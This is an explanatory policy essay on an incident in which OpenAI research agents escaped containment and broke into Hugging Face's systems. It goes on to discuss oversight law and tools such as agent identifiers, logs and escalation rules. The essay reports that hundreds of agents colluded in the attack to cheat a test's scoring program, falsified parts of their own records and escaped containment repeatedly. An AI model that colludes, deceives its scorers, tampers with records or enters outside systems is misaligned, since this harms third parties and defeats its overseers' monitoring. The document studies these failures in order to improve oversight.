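OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it did not know there was a reason to. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company learned of its own role about a week after the break-in. It had missed earlier opportunities. Staff who investigated the June alert found that agents were using an internal server to exchange messages, but according to OpenAI, the leaders with the authority to respond to incidents did not recognise how significant this was. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own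 systems, so even then its monitoring had not detected the harm to an outsider.

By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, had finished their runs, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The end of those runs did more to slow the attack than any decision by a supervisor at OpenAI. A shorter limit on how long each agent could run might have prevented more of the attack.

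### What the independent investigation could establish

This detail comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined mainly because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test.

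In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the agents' motive as stealing solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents instead seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored, so that they could deceive the scoring program. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed this motive.

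OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, and the agreed questions did not cover how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they note it. As a result, the investigators could explain much more about the agents than about the people who were supposed to oversee them.

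The records were also too large for people to read. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). At 250 words a minute, reading a transcript of two million tokens would take about 100 hours. The investigators searched the material with AI agents that mostly ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of the record, although the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

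### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state argues that this conduct makes OpenAI a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

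California has good evidence that OpenAI had warnings. Two alerts preceded the break-in, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that the suit also alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. That number needs more explanation, since an escape that staff caught at once is very different from a break-in lasting days. The nuisance claim may be harder to establish. The main victim was one company, so the court will have to decide whether the risk to everyone else is enough to support the claim.

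California Attorney General Bonta rejects the idea that people can "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The suit targets OpenAI, not the on-call staff who let the June test continue. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

Other states have asked for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one that OpenAI "released". OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The difference matters because many AI rules apply only once a product is on the market or in use.

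### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
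- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

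High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. A listed system can be exempt from the rules, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that books train tickets or writes software usually would not.

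Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 covers overseers' understanding as well as their power to intervene, so it demands more than keeping a person in the loop. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that overseers need both, and that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. The developers in the interview study had every power that Article 14 lists, yet many only partly understood what their agents had produced. An employer that gives one person 20 agents to supervise could provide all the necessary controls and still not get effective oversight.

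Stopping an agent safely can also be difficult. Suppose an agent is moving 500 customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. If someone stops it halfway, each database contains 250 records and neither is usable. The designer has to plan for this in advance, either by having the agent keep the originals until it finishes or by giving it a way to undo what it has done.

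Article 14 of the EU AI Act would probably not have helped Hugging Face even if it had been in force. The Act generally excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market. The article also gives powers only to the people who oversee the system for the organisation using it, not to outsiders whose computers the system enters.

### State laws on frontier developers

Several American states regulate frontier developers, the companies that develop the most capable models, but do not specify what an individual overseer must be able to do.

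| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits, in addition to duties similar to California's | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

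A safety framework sets out how a company assesses and limits severe risks. Under SB 53, it must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, so the law covers activities that Article 14 does not. This is an advantage because OpenAI's prototype caused damage without ever being on the market.

The reporting duties would have been less useful in July. A deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident does not help while the developer is unaware of it. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before either deadline. The reports also go to the state, whereas Hugging Face needed to hear from OpenAI directly.

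It is also uncertain whether California's law would require a report of such a break-in. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents seem to have been trying to deceive an automated scoring program, so lawyers could argue either way. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a company's agents enter someone else's systems without permission.

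Audits might do more to prevent an incident, since an auditor could check whether staff know when to stop a test and whether warnings reach the people in charge. Wijk and colleagues had to leave these questions out. An auditor can answer them only if the company cannot exclude them from the audit's scope.

### Agent identifiers

Some researchers want shared infrastructure that would let outsiders recognise agents and trace their actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring.

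An identifier would work much like a number plate. The agent would present it to a website, and the site's owner could use it to look up the company responsible and report a problem. To be useful, the identifier's record would need to list a contact who could stop the agent, much as robotaxi companies in California must have a contact for first responders.

Identifiers work best for agents that behave well. An agent using someone else's credentials, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, has no reason to identify itself. But OpenAI reports that the name of one of its servers appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. A public list linking server names to emergency contacts might have helped the two companies make the connection sooner, even though the agents never identified themselves.

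The main objections to identifying agents concern privacy and the power of large companies. If every agent carried its user's name, websites could track what people did through their agents. An identifier could instead name only the company operating the agent, which would reveal the user only under a legal order. Large websites might also accept only agents from a few big companies, which would be harder to prevent and would hurt small firms and people who run models themselves. If a site refuses all unidentified agents, their operators have a reason to disguise them as human visitors, and the site may respond by demanding identification from people too.

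### Activity logs

A log of an agent's actions could show what happened and who was responsible, as audit trails do for stock markets. The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to record incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

The Hugging Face case shows that the company should store such logs where its agents cannot change them, and that ideally the affected party should have its own record to compare. Somebody also has to pay for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript if the total is divided among the transcripts alone. A small business could not afford an inquiry on this scale.

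Logs also create a risk, because an agent that handles someone's email may copy private messages and passwords into them. A company could keep basic details of each action, such as its time, site and type, for a year, and delete the full text after a few weeks unless somebody reported a problem. Investigators would lose some evidence of the agent's reasoning, but they could still tell which systems it had entered.

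### Escalation rules

Escalation rules determine when an agent must ask a person and when staff must stop it. Foster lists allocating attention as the central problem in overseeing agents, whereas overseeing older software mainly meant issuing commands. If each approval takes 15 seconds, an agent that asks 200 times a day takes up 50 minutes of its user's time, and the user will probably start approving requests without reading them. It would be better for the agent to ask only before actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as making a payment or deleting files.

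Rules for staff matter just as much. If OpenAI had required its staff to stop any test in which agents reached systems outside their assigned area, and to investigate afterwards, they might have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Stopping alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI took the affected server offline on 5 July, resumed testing two days later, and the agents found another way out. A better rule would also require somebody outside the research team to confirm that the repair worked before testing resumed, as with Waymo's return to California's freeways.

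Such rules cost money because most alerts are harmless. If a company stops 100 tests a year and each stop costs $50,000 in lost time, it pays $5 million. This is worthwhile if it prevents one break-in a year that would cause more than $5 million of damage. But because outsiders such as Hugging Face bear much of that damage, the company is likely to stop too few tests unless the law makes it pay for the harm its agents do to others.
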